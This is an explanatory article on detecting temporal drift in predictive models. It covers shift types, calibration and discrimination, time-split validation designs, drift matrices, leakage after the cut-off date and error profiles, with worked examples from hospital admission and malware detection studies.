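# Testing predictive models for temporal drift with time-split validation, feature importance and error patterns

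## What temporal drift is and why one test set cannot show it

A predictive model is a formula or program that uses the known features of a case, written X, to estimate an unknown outcome, written Y. Developers fit the model to past records that contain both, then apply it to new cases for which they have only the features. Temporal drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of X and Y, meaning how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. For example, customers age, hospitals open and close wards, and clinics switch laboratory equipment. The patterns in old records may then fit new ones badly.

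Hospital admission will serve as a running example. In an emergency department, a triage nurse records each patient's complaint and ranks its urgency. Some hours later, the patient is either admitted to a ward or sent home. Estimating early who will need a bed helps the hospital plan. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model to do this for a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. They used XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The features came from the triage record and included age, means of arrival, urgency category, presenting complaint, and the time since the patient's last visit and last admission. About 30% of visits ended in admission. The team trained the model on visits from 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on every quarter from 2018 to 2023, about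 455,000 visits.

### Kinds of change

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the hospital, P(X) is the mix of patients who arrive, and P(Y|X) is the chance of admission for a patient with given features. P(Y) is the overall admission rate, and P(X|Y) is the mix of features among admitted patients and among discharged patients. The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

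- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same: more elderly people arrive, but an 80-year-old with chest pain is as likely to get a bed as before.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same: patients ill enough for a ward make up 40% of arrivals instead of 30%, but the ill and the less ill each look as they always did.
- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X): the hospital closes its short-stay ward, and doctors send home patients whom they would once have admitted.

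Label shift can also alter P(Y|X), even though the distribution of features within each class stays the same, as Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*. If the admission rate rises from 30% to 40%, the overall odds of admission rise from 3/7 to 2/3, a factor of 14/9 or about 1.56. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds rise by that same factor, so someone with a 50% chance of admission under the old rate now has a 61% chance. Unlike other changes in P(Y|X), label shift can be corrected by multiplying the odds in every prediction by a single factor.

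Papers name the types of drift inconsistently, so two that both report "concept drift" may have found quite different things. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the competing terms, showing that covariate shift is also called "virtual drift" and concept shift "real concept drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, while *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) counts any change in P(X) as covariate drift and adds the word "pure" when P(Y|X) stays the same.

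Real changes are rarely of a single type. Moving all the feature values in one direction can change both P(X) and P(Y|X), so Souza and colleagues see no reason to accept the claim in an older taxonomy that simultaneous changes are rare. If a thermometer starts to read one degree high, for example, the distribution of recorded temperatures changes, and so does the chance of admission at any given reading. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, describe temporal shift as simultaneous covariate, label and concept shift.

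Changes also differ in pace. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, contrasts the slow rise of life expectancy with the rapid fall in deaths from an infectious disease after vaccination begins. Some authors divide slow change into "incremental" drift, which passes through a series of intermediate states, and "gradual" drift, in which the old and new patterns coexist and the new one becomes more frequent. Change can also recur, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example. Recurring change is easy to miss because a model trained on one winter may look stable when its developers test it on the next.

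### Measuring performance

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If the outcome is hospital admission, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen discharged patient. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, observe that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change its AUROC, although even women at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

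Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies: of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should end up on a ward. Two numbers summarise it, and both come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds of the prediction)

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme (too close to 0% and 100%), and above 1 they are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and its ideal value is 0. If it is positive, the predictions are too low on average, and if it is negative, they are too high. On 894 later patients, the ovarian cancer model had a good AUROC (0.91) and a good slope (0.93), but its intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted.

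The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It also depends on how common the outcome is. If a model assigns every patient the overall rate p, its Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an outcome that half the patients have and about 0.01 for an outcome that 1% have. A Brier score can therefore improve from one year to the next just because the outcome became rarer.

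Different kinds of shift affect these measures differently. Pure label shift does not change a fixed model's AUROC, because the distributions of scores among admitted patients and among discharged patients stay the same. It does change calibration. In the example above, a model that was perfectly calibrated at a 30% admission rate would have an intercept of 0.44 (the logarithm of 14/9) at 40%. Covariate shift can lower AUROC without affecting calibration. If a model gives the right probability for every kind of patient, it stays calibrated, but its AUROC falls when patients become more alike and therefore harder to tell apart. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models on outside data, where the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences between the patients brought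 it back to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from a more uniform population rather than from any fault in the models' ranking.

In practice, calibration tends to worsen before discrimination does. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a model that kept an AUROC of 0.88 on a later group of patients but had a calibration intercept of −1.23 and a slope of 0.58, although neither the features nor the outcome rate had changed significantly. The group had only 152 patients, but the confidence intervals excluded the ideal values of 0 and 1. The Perth admission model showed the same pattern on a far larger scale. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the 2016–17 data and averaged 0.875 over the six later years, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates across bands of risk, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. Its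 forecast of daily admissions went from almost exact to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds.

### Why a random split flatters a model

Most developers would not have seen this, because the usual test ignores dates. They shuffle all their records, train on perhaps 80% of them, and score the model on the remaining 20%. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases. But if the records run from 2016 to 2023, the shuffle puts patients from every month of 2023 into the training set, including records that reflect the closed ward and the new intake form. The test then measures how well the model predicts other cases from the same period it was trained on. In use, the model would have no records from the period it must predict.

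*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares random and time-ordered splits of sensor readings taken every second aboard a Canadian coast guard ship. Under a random split, nearly every test reading has close neighbours in time in the training set, and each of the six models had similar training and test scores. When the researchers trained on the earliest 80% of readings and tested on the rest, the gap between the two scores widened sharply for the tree-based models, and the ranking of the two model families reversed. A random split can therefore lead a developer to overrate a model and to choose the wrong one.

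Related records on both sides of a split can inflate the test score further. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict which lines of a program will later disappear. Their concordance, a ranking score read like the AUROC, was 0.83 when the split was by file, about 0.75 when lines from the same batch of edits stayed on one side, and 0.72 when the test ran forward in time. Most of the gap between 0.83 and 0.72 came from batches with lines on both sides of the split. Repeat visits by one patient could have the same effect in hospital data. *bioLeak* (2026), on software for finding such leaks, lists subtler sources, including features that record a later laboratory result and preprocessing steps that use future observations.

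Random splits overstate model performance by widely varying amounts. For flight delays, *Aeolus* (2025) reports an AUROC that is 0.057 higher on average under a random split than under a split by time. *Predicting insect outbreaks using machine learning* found an overstatement of 10% for one model of pine beetle attacks. Such comparisons can mix the effect of time order with that of training set size, because a time-ordered test often leaves fewer records for training. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, removed that difference by shuffling the same data into training sets of matching size. Across 14 datasets with real dates, the random split still inflated AUROC by 0.023 on average, but the effect was positive in only 57% of them. On 92 currency datasets used as a control, the effect was −0.006, which indicates that a random split does little harm when the data do not drift.

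A developer also cannot correct a random-split score by subtracting a standard amount. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained three models on five days of advertising clicks and tested them on the next day. A random split overstated their AUROC by about 0.014. When Liu moved the whole experiment forward by one day, the overstatement disappeared, perhaps partly because the training sets were now closer in size. Yet for logistic regression, the simplest model, the calibration error measured on the random split was only about half the true next-day error both times.

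The objection to random test sets does not apply to every random selection from records before the cut-off date. Developers also set aside validation data, which they use to choose between versions of a model. Cai and Ye kept the test set later in time but drew the validation data at random from the earlier records. The models then did better on the later test than when the newest of those records were used for validation, because holding back the newest records removes the training cases most like those the model will face. But random selection was less stable, and a revised split by time performed about as well.

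A single later test set solves only part of the problem. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises against one split by date during development, since training on the older half yields an outdated model and training on the newer half leaves only older data to test it on. Van Calster and colleagues, in their paper on validated models, call even a sound test on later data "only a snapshot". Their example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, against an observed death rate of 4.1%. By 2011 the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the observed rate had fallen to 2.8%, while the AUROC showed no steady decline. A single test in either year could have shown that the model overestimated risk, but only a series of tests could show that the gap was widening. In Perth, most of the deterioration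 came between 2020 and 2022, so a test that stopped in 2018 would have missed it.

### Three questions for every window

The alternative is to divide the later records into successive windows, such as months or years, and test a fixed model, trained only once, on each window. These tests check whether the model's performance, its errors or the features it relies on have changed.

A second admission model, from Southampton in England, shows why one answer is not enough for all three. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained it on visits from before COVID-19. During the pandemic, its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Its average precision (which reflects the share of flagged patients who are admitted) rose, but only because a larger share of all patients needed admission. At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions,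 the added errors were false alarms. The team also tracked feature importance with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features, and found that breathing rate and means of arrival had become more important. In the first weeks of March 2020, the patients had already changed, but the AUROC had not measurably fallen.

In an invented example, a fixed model flags likely admissions among 1,000 patients in each of spring, summer and autumn. In summer, new software leaves the means of arrival blank for many patients, so the predictions depend less on that feature and the model flags fewer patients. By autumn the field is complete again, and the patients have the same features as those in spring. But the short-stay ward has closed, and doctors send home 100 people whom they would have admitted in spring.

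| Window | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed admissions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 200 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Summer | 150 | 50 | 150 | 80% |
| Autumn | 120 | 180 | 80 | 74% |

Accuracy stays at 80% from spring to summer, but the model misses 50% more admissions and relies on different features. In autumn, accuracy drops and false alarms rise to 180, but each feature contributes to the predictions exactly as it did in spring because the same model is scoring patients with the same features.

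## How to split data by time

A developer with several years of dated records can build tests that vary the test window, the age of the training data, or the amount of training data. If a test varies more than one of these at once, the developer cannot tell which one changed the score.

### One cut-off date

In the simplest design, the developer picks a date, trains the model on records from before it, and tests on records from after it. *Risk assessment of stock market manipulation* applied this design to shares listed in China. The researchers trained their models on data from 2015–2020, used 2021 for validation, and tested on 2022 and 2023. A model that combined company announcements with numerical data had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.714 for one that used only the announcements. The comparison is fair because both models were tested on the same later cases. But a score from one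 later window can't show whether the announcement-only model got worse over time or was weak from the start.

The validation year also leaves a gap, which Cai and Ye call training lag, between the training and test data. In the share study, the newest training record was a year old when the test period began. A developer can close the gap by using the 2021 data to choose the settings and then retraining the model with those settings on data from 2015–2021.

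### A fixed model on successive windows

Williams and colleagues used this design in Perth, with quarterly windows. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* applies the same design to classifiers that predict whether a bacterium will resist an antibiotic, training them on samples from 2023 and testing them on each of the next three half-years.

Apart from chance, any change in a fixed model's score comes from the data. The patterns it learned may no longer hold, or the new cases may be harder for any model to predict, even one trained on recent records.

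Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed a way to condense a series of scores into one number. They trained detectors of malicious Android apps on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). Their summary, the area under time (AUT), joins the monthly scores f(1), f(2), …, f(N) with straight lines and takes the average height:

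AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Over the 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin, a linear detector that uses the same features. But Drebin was better for the first few months, so it would suit a team that retrains often. AUT is an average, so it doesn't show how performance changes over time. A steady score of 0.6 and a straight-line fall from 0.9 to 0.3 both give an AUT of 0.6.

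The length of the test period also matters. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) drew a new sample of 259,230 apps and tested on four years instead of two. Drebin scored 0.47 and the network 0.36, reversing their order from the two-year test.

### Refitting at every date

The developer can train a new model at the end of each year and test it on the next, instead of following one model over time. The training data may be the whole history or only the most recent years. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tested predictions about loans in every year from 2010 to 2018. One of its policies refitted the model on the previous three years, so the model for 2015 learned from loans issued in 2012–2014. This approach estimates how well an organisation would have done with regular updates, but it cannot measure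 how a model ages, because each model is tested only on the following year.

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) combines refitting with long follow-up in a framework called EMDOT. The framework addresses a common omission, as none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had taken time into account when testing models. EMDOT treats every year (or every month, for COVID-19) as a simulated deployment date. The researchers trained a model on the data up to that date, then tested it on held-out cases from the same period and on all cases from every later period. They describe a model as three years stale when it is tested three years after its deployment date.

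They ran this procedure on six sources of American medical data, including cancer registries from 1975 to 2013, records of 941,140 hospital patients with COVID-19, and chest X-rays. On all the data except the X-rays, they compared logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a neural network. They also trained each type of model on a random split of data from the entire period. In most years, the random-split model scored higher than any model trained only on data available by then.

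The random split could also mislead a developer choosing between models. The neural network had the highest random-split AUROC for both colon cancer (0.869, against 0.863 for logistic regression) and lung cancer (0.898, against 0.894). In the simulated deployments, logistic regression overtook the network after about five years for colon cancer and four for lung cancer.

EMDOT also separates the age of the training data from its amount. Zhou and colleagues trained one set of models on all earlier data and another on only the last four periods. Since the full history contains more cases, they added a control trained on a random sample of the full history that was the same size as the recent set.

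- On the X-rays, intensive-care records, liver transplant candidates and a small set of COVID-19 patients from Pennsylvania, stale models did better if they had learned from the full history. The reduced sample performed about as well as the recent data, so the advantage probably came from the number of cases.
- On the national COVID-19 data, models trained on recent data beat both alternatives however stale they were, so recency mattered more than quantity.
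- On breast and lung cancer, models trained on recent data fell behind even the reduced sample once they were 8 to 22 years stale. The registries had introduced some important fields and later dropped them. A model trained only while those fields existed may have come to depend on them.

### One test year, training data of different ages

A developer can also keep the test window fixed and vary the age of the training data. This tests every model on the same cases, so differences in their performance cannot come from one test period being harder than another.

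Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, used this design to check a warning system for an intensive care unit in Bern. Every five minutes, the system estimates whether a patient will go into circulatory failure within eight hours, and the full version had an AUROC of 0.94. The researchers trained eight models, one on each year from 2008 to 2015, and tested them on patients admitted in 2016. They reduced the training sets to a comparable size of 2,366 patients.

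Models trained on later years had slightly higher AUROCs. A straight line fitted to the eight values sloped upward (p = 0.051), but precision at a fixed recall showed no trend. This is weak evidence that the training data went out of date, and eight points are too few to provide much stronger evidence. The training sets were also small. The full system learned from many more patients and may have picked up finer patterns that go out of date at a different rate.

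*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports a similar experiment in Hong Kong, with 2018 as the test year. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 after training on data from 2008, 0.881 with 2013 data and 0.878 with 2017 data. The researchers suggest that the 2013 data happened to suit 2018 especially well, but the 0.003 gap between 2013 and 2017 could easily be chance.

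Newer training data sometimes brings no benefit. *Dyport*, a benchmark for software that proposes undiscovered links between biomedical concepts, trained two copies of one system on the research literature, one up to 2015 and the other up to 2020, and tested both on 2021. For links between proteins and genes, both had an AUROC of 0.676. For links between proteins and organic chemicals, the scores were 0.772 and 0.774. But when *Dyport* moved the test date instead, performance varied with the distance between training and test dates. Together, these results suggest that the later test cases had changed in a way that newer training data did not help with.

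Comparing older and newer training data isolates the effect of the data's age only if the training sets are the same size. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* fixed a test year starting in February 2019 and trained models on the preceding 1 to 24 months. Going from 1 month to 24 raised the AUROC by 8% for planned admissions and 5% for emergencies, but going from 12 to 24 added less than 1%. Each extra month made the training data both larger and older on average, so the paper also compared progressively older training sets of equal size.

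*Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) describes models trained on data up to successive dates and scored on the same later data. It treats the general trend in their scores as confirmation of concept drift. But covariate shift could produce the same trend, and so could the smaller training sets that usually come with earlier cut-offs.

### The drift matrix

A drift matrix puts these designs into one table. The entry M_ij is the performance of model i, trained on data up to the end of window i, when tested on window j. Here is an invented example for hospital admission, with AUROC as the measure:

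| Trained through | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 2022 | | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2023 | | | 0.78 |

Each row shows a fixed model's scores in later years, and each column compares models with different cut-off dates on the same patients. The first scores in the rows (0.84, 0.82 and 0.78) are what the hospital would get by refitting every year.

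Between 2022 and 2024, the 2021 model lost 8 points, counting 0.01 as a point. A developer who saw only the top row might conclude that the model was out of date and that newer data would restore it. But a model refitted through 2023 scores only 0.78 in 2024. The loss divides into two parts:

M(2021, 2022) − M(2021, 2024) = [M(2023, 2024) − M(2021, 2024)] + [M(2021, 2022) − M(2023, 2024)]

0.08 = 0.02 + 0.06

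Refitting recovers 2 of the 8 lost points. Both models were tested on the same 2024 patients, so the gap between them cannot be due to 2024 being a harder year to predict. However, the refitted model had two more years of training data, so some of its gain may come from having more data rather than more recent data.

The other 6 points are the difference between two models, each tested one year after its cut-off. The later year may have been harder to predict, for instance because the patients had become more alike, or there may have been a sudden change in early 2024 that no model trained through 2023 could have learned, or both. To distinguish these, the developer can train and test a model within 2024, using separate patients and a similar amount of training data. If this model also scores about 0.78, the year was probably harder to predict from these features. If it scores 0.84, the patterns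 probably changed after the 2023 cut-off.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) makes a similar comparison in the matrix by expressing each score relative to an "oracle", a reference model for the test period. It uses these relative scores to calculate how long a model stays reliable and how long drift takes to become evident. On a set of satellite images, drift took about six years to become evident for most models. Both durations depend on chosen thresholds, and neither could exceed the seven years of available data.

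Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used drift matrices to compare types of neural network on three tasks: telling male from female faces in 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, predicting star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and assigning scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025 to subjects. They set aside a random 30% of each window and trained on the remaining 70% of that window and all earlier ones. For windows after the cut-off, they tested on every case. They then summarised each matrix with three numbers:

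- In-distribution score: the average of M_ii, from the held-out cases in the last training window.
- Future score: the average of M_ij over all windows j later than i.
- Decay: the loss of performance from the first average to the second.

On the portraits, the best convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, had an in-distribution accuracy of about 92.8% and lost almost 14 points on future years. The smallest network of the simplest type, which has no built-in information about how an image is laid out, started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. On the Amazon reviews, recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, had the lowest initial error and the largest increase in error. On the preprints, nearly all the models started within a point of each other and lost about 3 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that fit their training period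 most closely degrade fastest.

Decay alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, though. The convolutional networks averaged 79% on future portraits, against 62% for the simplest network. Guessing gives 50%, so the simplest network, which started at 69.3%, could fall only 19.3 points before reaching chance. It lost 37% of its initial advantage over guessing, while the convolutional networks lost about 32%. The convolutional networks' lead disappeared at the longest gaps, where every network was close to guessing. The type of network may not be the only cause of the differences in decay, because the networks also differed in size, and the smallest versions of several types decayed less than the larger ones.

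### Information from after the cut-off date

Training data split by date can still contain later information, often because it includes outcomes that nobody knew at the time. In EMDOT's cancer data, a model simulated as if built in 2000 is trained on patients diagnosed that year, but the outcome is five-year survival, which would not be known until 2005. A real developer in 2000 would have had complete outcomes only for patients diagnosed by 1995, so the newest training data would already have been five years old when the model was first used. For lung cancer, the neural network's advantage over logistic regression did not last as long as that delay.

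The loan study's schedule has the same problem, since a lender at the start of 2015 did not yet know how every loan issued in 2014 would turn out. Velarde, Weichert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* that, in fraud and similar risks, it can take months to recognise that an activity was anomalous.

If outcomes take a time h to become known, a model meant for use at date t should learn only from cases dated t − h or earlier. Adding newer cases whose outcomes are already known would bias the training data. In 2000, for example, five-year survival was known only for those patients diagnosed in 1999 who had already died.

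Labels can also change after they first appear. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in December 2016 because antivirus verdicts on whether an app is malicious take about a year to settle. This made the test labels more reliable, but a detector actually trained at the end of 2014 would have had to learn from less settled labels.

The same person may also appear on both sides of the cut-off, for example by visiting a hospital in 2017 and again in 2019. Removing returning patients is not always right, because the model will be used on them in practice. A developer who wants to know how well the model performs on new patients can score them separately from returning ones.

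Overlapping measurements are a more serious problem. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Fault Diagnosis* describes factory sensor data cut into segments of 700 readings, each starting one reading after the previous segment starts. Neighbouring segments share 99.86% of their readings, so even a split by date would leave near-copies on either side of the cut-off. Leaving a gap at least one segment long at the cut-off removes them. For medical records, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* advises separating patients before creating overlapping segments, and excluding any feature recorded after the prediction is made.

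Preprocessing can also leak future information into the training data, for example when a developer fills in missing blood pressures from 2017 with the average for 2016–2023. Hyland and colleagues avoided this by repeating the whole procedure, from filling in missing values to choosing settings, within each temporal split. They used later blood tests to decide whether a patient had been in circulatory failure at a given moment, which is legitimate for an outcome, but for the features they used a separate method that relied only on earlier data. Kan and colleagues reduced more than two million app features to 10,000 by ranking them on the 2014 training data alone, which also avoided leakage.

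Pretrained models make such leaks harder to avoid. All of Holzinger and Colletti's text networks used pretrained language models, mostly RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. A network nominally trained through 2005 therefore used language representations learned from much later text. The researchers cite RoBERTa's prior exposure to the vocabulary as a reason performance on the preprints fell so little.

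### Realistic mixtures of cases

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test of a malware detector:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test window, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious apps in the test data must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They then measured how breaking these rules changes a detector's score. With 10% malware throughout, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 on a random split and 0.58 on a test that followed all three rules. For MamaDroid, a detector based on how an app's functions call one another, the scores were 0.83 and 0.32. In Kan and colleagues' larger sample, Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and the neural network's from 0.84 to 0.36.

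The second rule matters because researchers often collect harmless and malicious apps from different sources. If one group is newer, a detector can separate them by signs of age, such as calls to functions that did not exist when the older apps were written. This can make the measured score too high or too low. With mismatched dates, Drebin's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 in the first study but fell from 0.47 to 0.30 in the second. A hospital test would have the same flaw if the admitted patients came from one year and the discharged patients from another.

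The third rule keeps precision from being misleading, since precision depends on the share of malicious apps in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it flags 80 malicious and 45 harmless apps, for a precision of 64% and an F1 score of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector flags 720 malicious and 5 harmless apps, for a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.89.

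An unrealistic ratio of malware to benign apps can also hide drift. If 90% of the apps are malware, a program that flags every app would score 0.95. When Pendlebury and colleagues used that ratio for both training and testing, MamaDroid scored 0.97 on a random split and 0.96 in time order, a difference too small to reveal much drift.

The rule does not apply to the training data, where developers may raise the share of malware to catch more of it, though this also causes more false alarms. Pendlebury and colleagues kept the share in the test data between 8% and 12% in every month. When the real share varies over time, this removes most label shift from the test, which helps to isolate other kinds of change. A hospital that wants to know how many beds its model would have predicted should instead keep each window's actual admission rate.

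### How large a window should be

Scores from small test windows vary by chance, and a developer may mistake that variation for drift or miss real drift because of it. *Construction and clinical validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model* describes a test on 152 later surgical patients, 36 of whom had wounds that healed poorly. The best model had an AUROC of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.816 to 0.932), and the researchers called its performance stable.

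The interval implies a standard error of about 0.030. If an earlier window had the same uncertainty, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 0.042. The two scores would have to differ by about 8 points (1.96 × 0.042) to fall outside the usual 95% margin, so the test could have missed a fall of several points. To narrow the margin to 3 points, each window would need roughly seven and a half times as many patients, or about 1,100, including 270 with poor healing.

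The number of cases with the rarer outcome usually matters more than the total number of cases. The Pennsylvania COVID-19 data in EMDOT covered 35,293 patients but only 1,516 deaths over 24 months, or about 63 a month. AUROC was especially uncertain early in the pandemic, when there were few patients. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute part of a performance drop in their last three months to a shortage of apps.

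Comparing two models on the same window is usually more precise than comparing one model across two windows, because an unusually hard batch of patients tends to lower both models' scores. The 2-point gain from refitting in the example may be easier to confirm than a 2-point loss from one year to the next. To estimate the uncertainty, the developer can draw patients from the window at random with replacement, score both models on each sample, and see how much the difference varies. Retraining the models with different random seeds does not measure this uncertainty, because every repeat uses the same test patients.

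Kan and colleagues suggest windows of a month for a two-year test and a week for a six-month test, provided that each contains enough cases. Shorter windows show more precisely when a sudden change began, while longer ones give steadier scores but average over changes within them. The dates may also be too coarse. Two of the hospital datasets that Zhou and colleagues used gave only a three-year range for each patient. The researchers assigned every patient to the middle year and suggest that this smoothing may partly explain why performance looked so stable in those datasets.

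## How errors change from one period to the next

A model can have the same AUROC in two windows but make very different errors in them, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a hospital acts at only one. An error profile records the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives at the working threshold in each window. It also includes the calibration intercept and slope, the same figures for each important group, and a confidence interval for every figure.

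The threshold should stay the same in every window and be based on the consequences of acting. For the ovarian cancer model, Van Calster and colleagues describe a common threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated. Some developers instead choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of events flagged, also called recall) and specificity (the share of non-events left unflagged). This treats both kinds of error as equally serious and implicitly sets the threshold at the event rate. Repeating it in every window would move the threshold whenever the event rate changed, and the developer could no longer tell whether the data or the threshold had changed the errors.

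### When events become rarer

Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases a year with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Events fall from 100 in the first year to 50 in the second, but the features of events and of non-events keep the same distributions, so this is pure label shift.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 50 |
| Events flagged | 70 | 35 |
| Events missed | 30 | 15 |
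| False alarms | 90 | 95 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 70% (60–78%) | 70% (56–81%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 90% (88–92%) | 90% (88–92%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 44% (36–51%) | 27% (20–35%) |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 88% (86–90%) | 89% (87–91%) |

As with the malware detectors, precision depends on the event rate, p:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

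Precision falls from 44% to 27% although the model discriminates exactly as well as before. Accuracy rises by one percentage point because the model recognises non-events better than events, and non-events are now more common. Staff see 2.7 false alarms for every event caught, up from 1.3, and may start to ignore the alerts. This is a problem, but a model that ranks cases better is not the obvious solution, because the ranking has not deteriorated.

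As events become rarer, the same threshold also corresponds to a lower true risk. If the threshold is 10% and the model was calibrated in the first year, a case at the threshold had a true risk of 10% that year. The overall odds of an event have since fallen from 1/9 to 1/19, which multiplies the odds in every case by 9/19. A case with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of 5%. To keep acting at a true risk of 10%, the organisation must either correct the predictions or raise the threshold for uncorrected predictions to 19%.

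With only 50 events in the second year, the confidence interval for sensitivity is 25 percentage points wide, so the developer could easily miss a real fall from 70% to 60%. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula for proportions. For AUROC and calibration, the developer can compute intervals by resampling the patients in the window, keeping each patient's records together.

### A stable AUROC with more false alarms

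*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* contains enough detail to build a profile for a real model. Researchers in Nanjing developed the model on patients who had surgery between January 2023 and March 2024, and set aside a random 30% as a test set. They then applied it unchanged to 152 patients from April to August 2024. In both tests, the model flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%.

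| | Random test set | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 278 | 152 |
| Patients with thirst | 147 | 77 |
| AUROC | 0.91 (0.87–0.94) | 0.88 (0.82–0.93) |
| Sensitivity | 86% (80–92%) | 96% (91–100%) |
| Specificity | 81% (74–87%) | 57% (46–69%) |
| Precision | 84% | 70% (61–79%) |
| Calibration intercept | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | −1.23 (−1.85 to −0.75) |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 (0.88–1.22) | 0.58 (0.45–0.79) |

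Among the later patients, the model missed only 3 of the 77 who became thirsty, but it raised false alarms for 32 of the 75 who did not. Precision fell from 84% to 70%, mainly because the predicted probabilities had become too high, which put more patients above the 50% threshold. The slightly lower rate of thirst would have reduced precision only to 82% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

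It is unclear why they became too high, since none of the six features had changed significantly when the researchers compared them one at a time. Yet the model flagged 70% of the later patients, against 55% of the random test set. Because the model was fixed, the later patients must have had different combinations of features, which separate tests on each feature would not detect.

The later period has so few patients that the interval for specificity spans 23 points, so the size of the deterioration is uncertain. An extra false alarm does little harm here, since it only prompts a nurse to ask the patient about thirst sooner. False alarms would matter far more if the model were used to choose an operation.

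### Level drift and structural drift

A developer who finds poor calibration needs to know how much of the model to replace. Many risk models are logistic regressions, which have the form

log-odds of the outcome = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where each x is a feature and each β is its coefficient, or weight. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, distinguish level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the baseline α moves while the coefficients stay put. Everyone's odds change by the same factor, and re-estimating the intercept corrects the predictions. In structural drift, the coefficients move, so the model gives some features too much weight and others too little. No change to the intercept can correct that, and the developer must refit the model.

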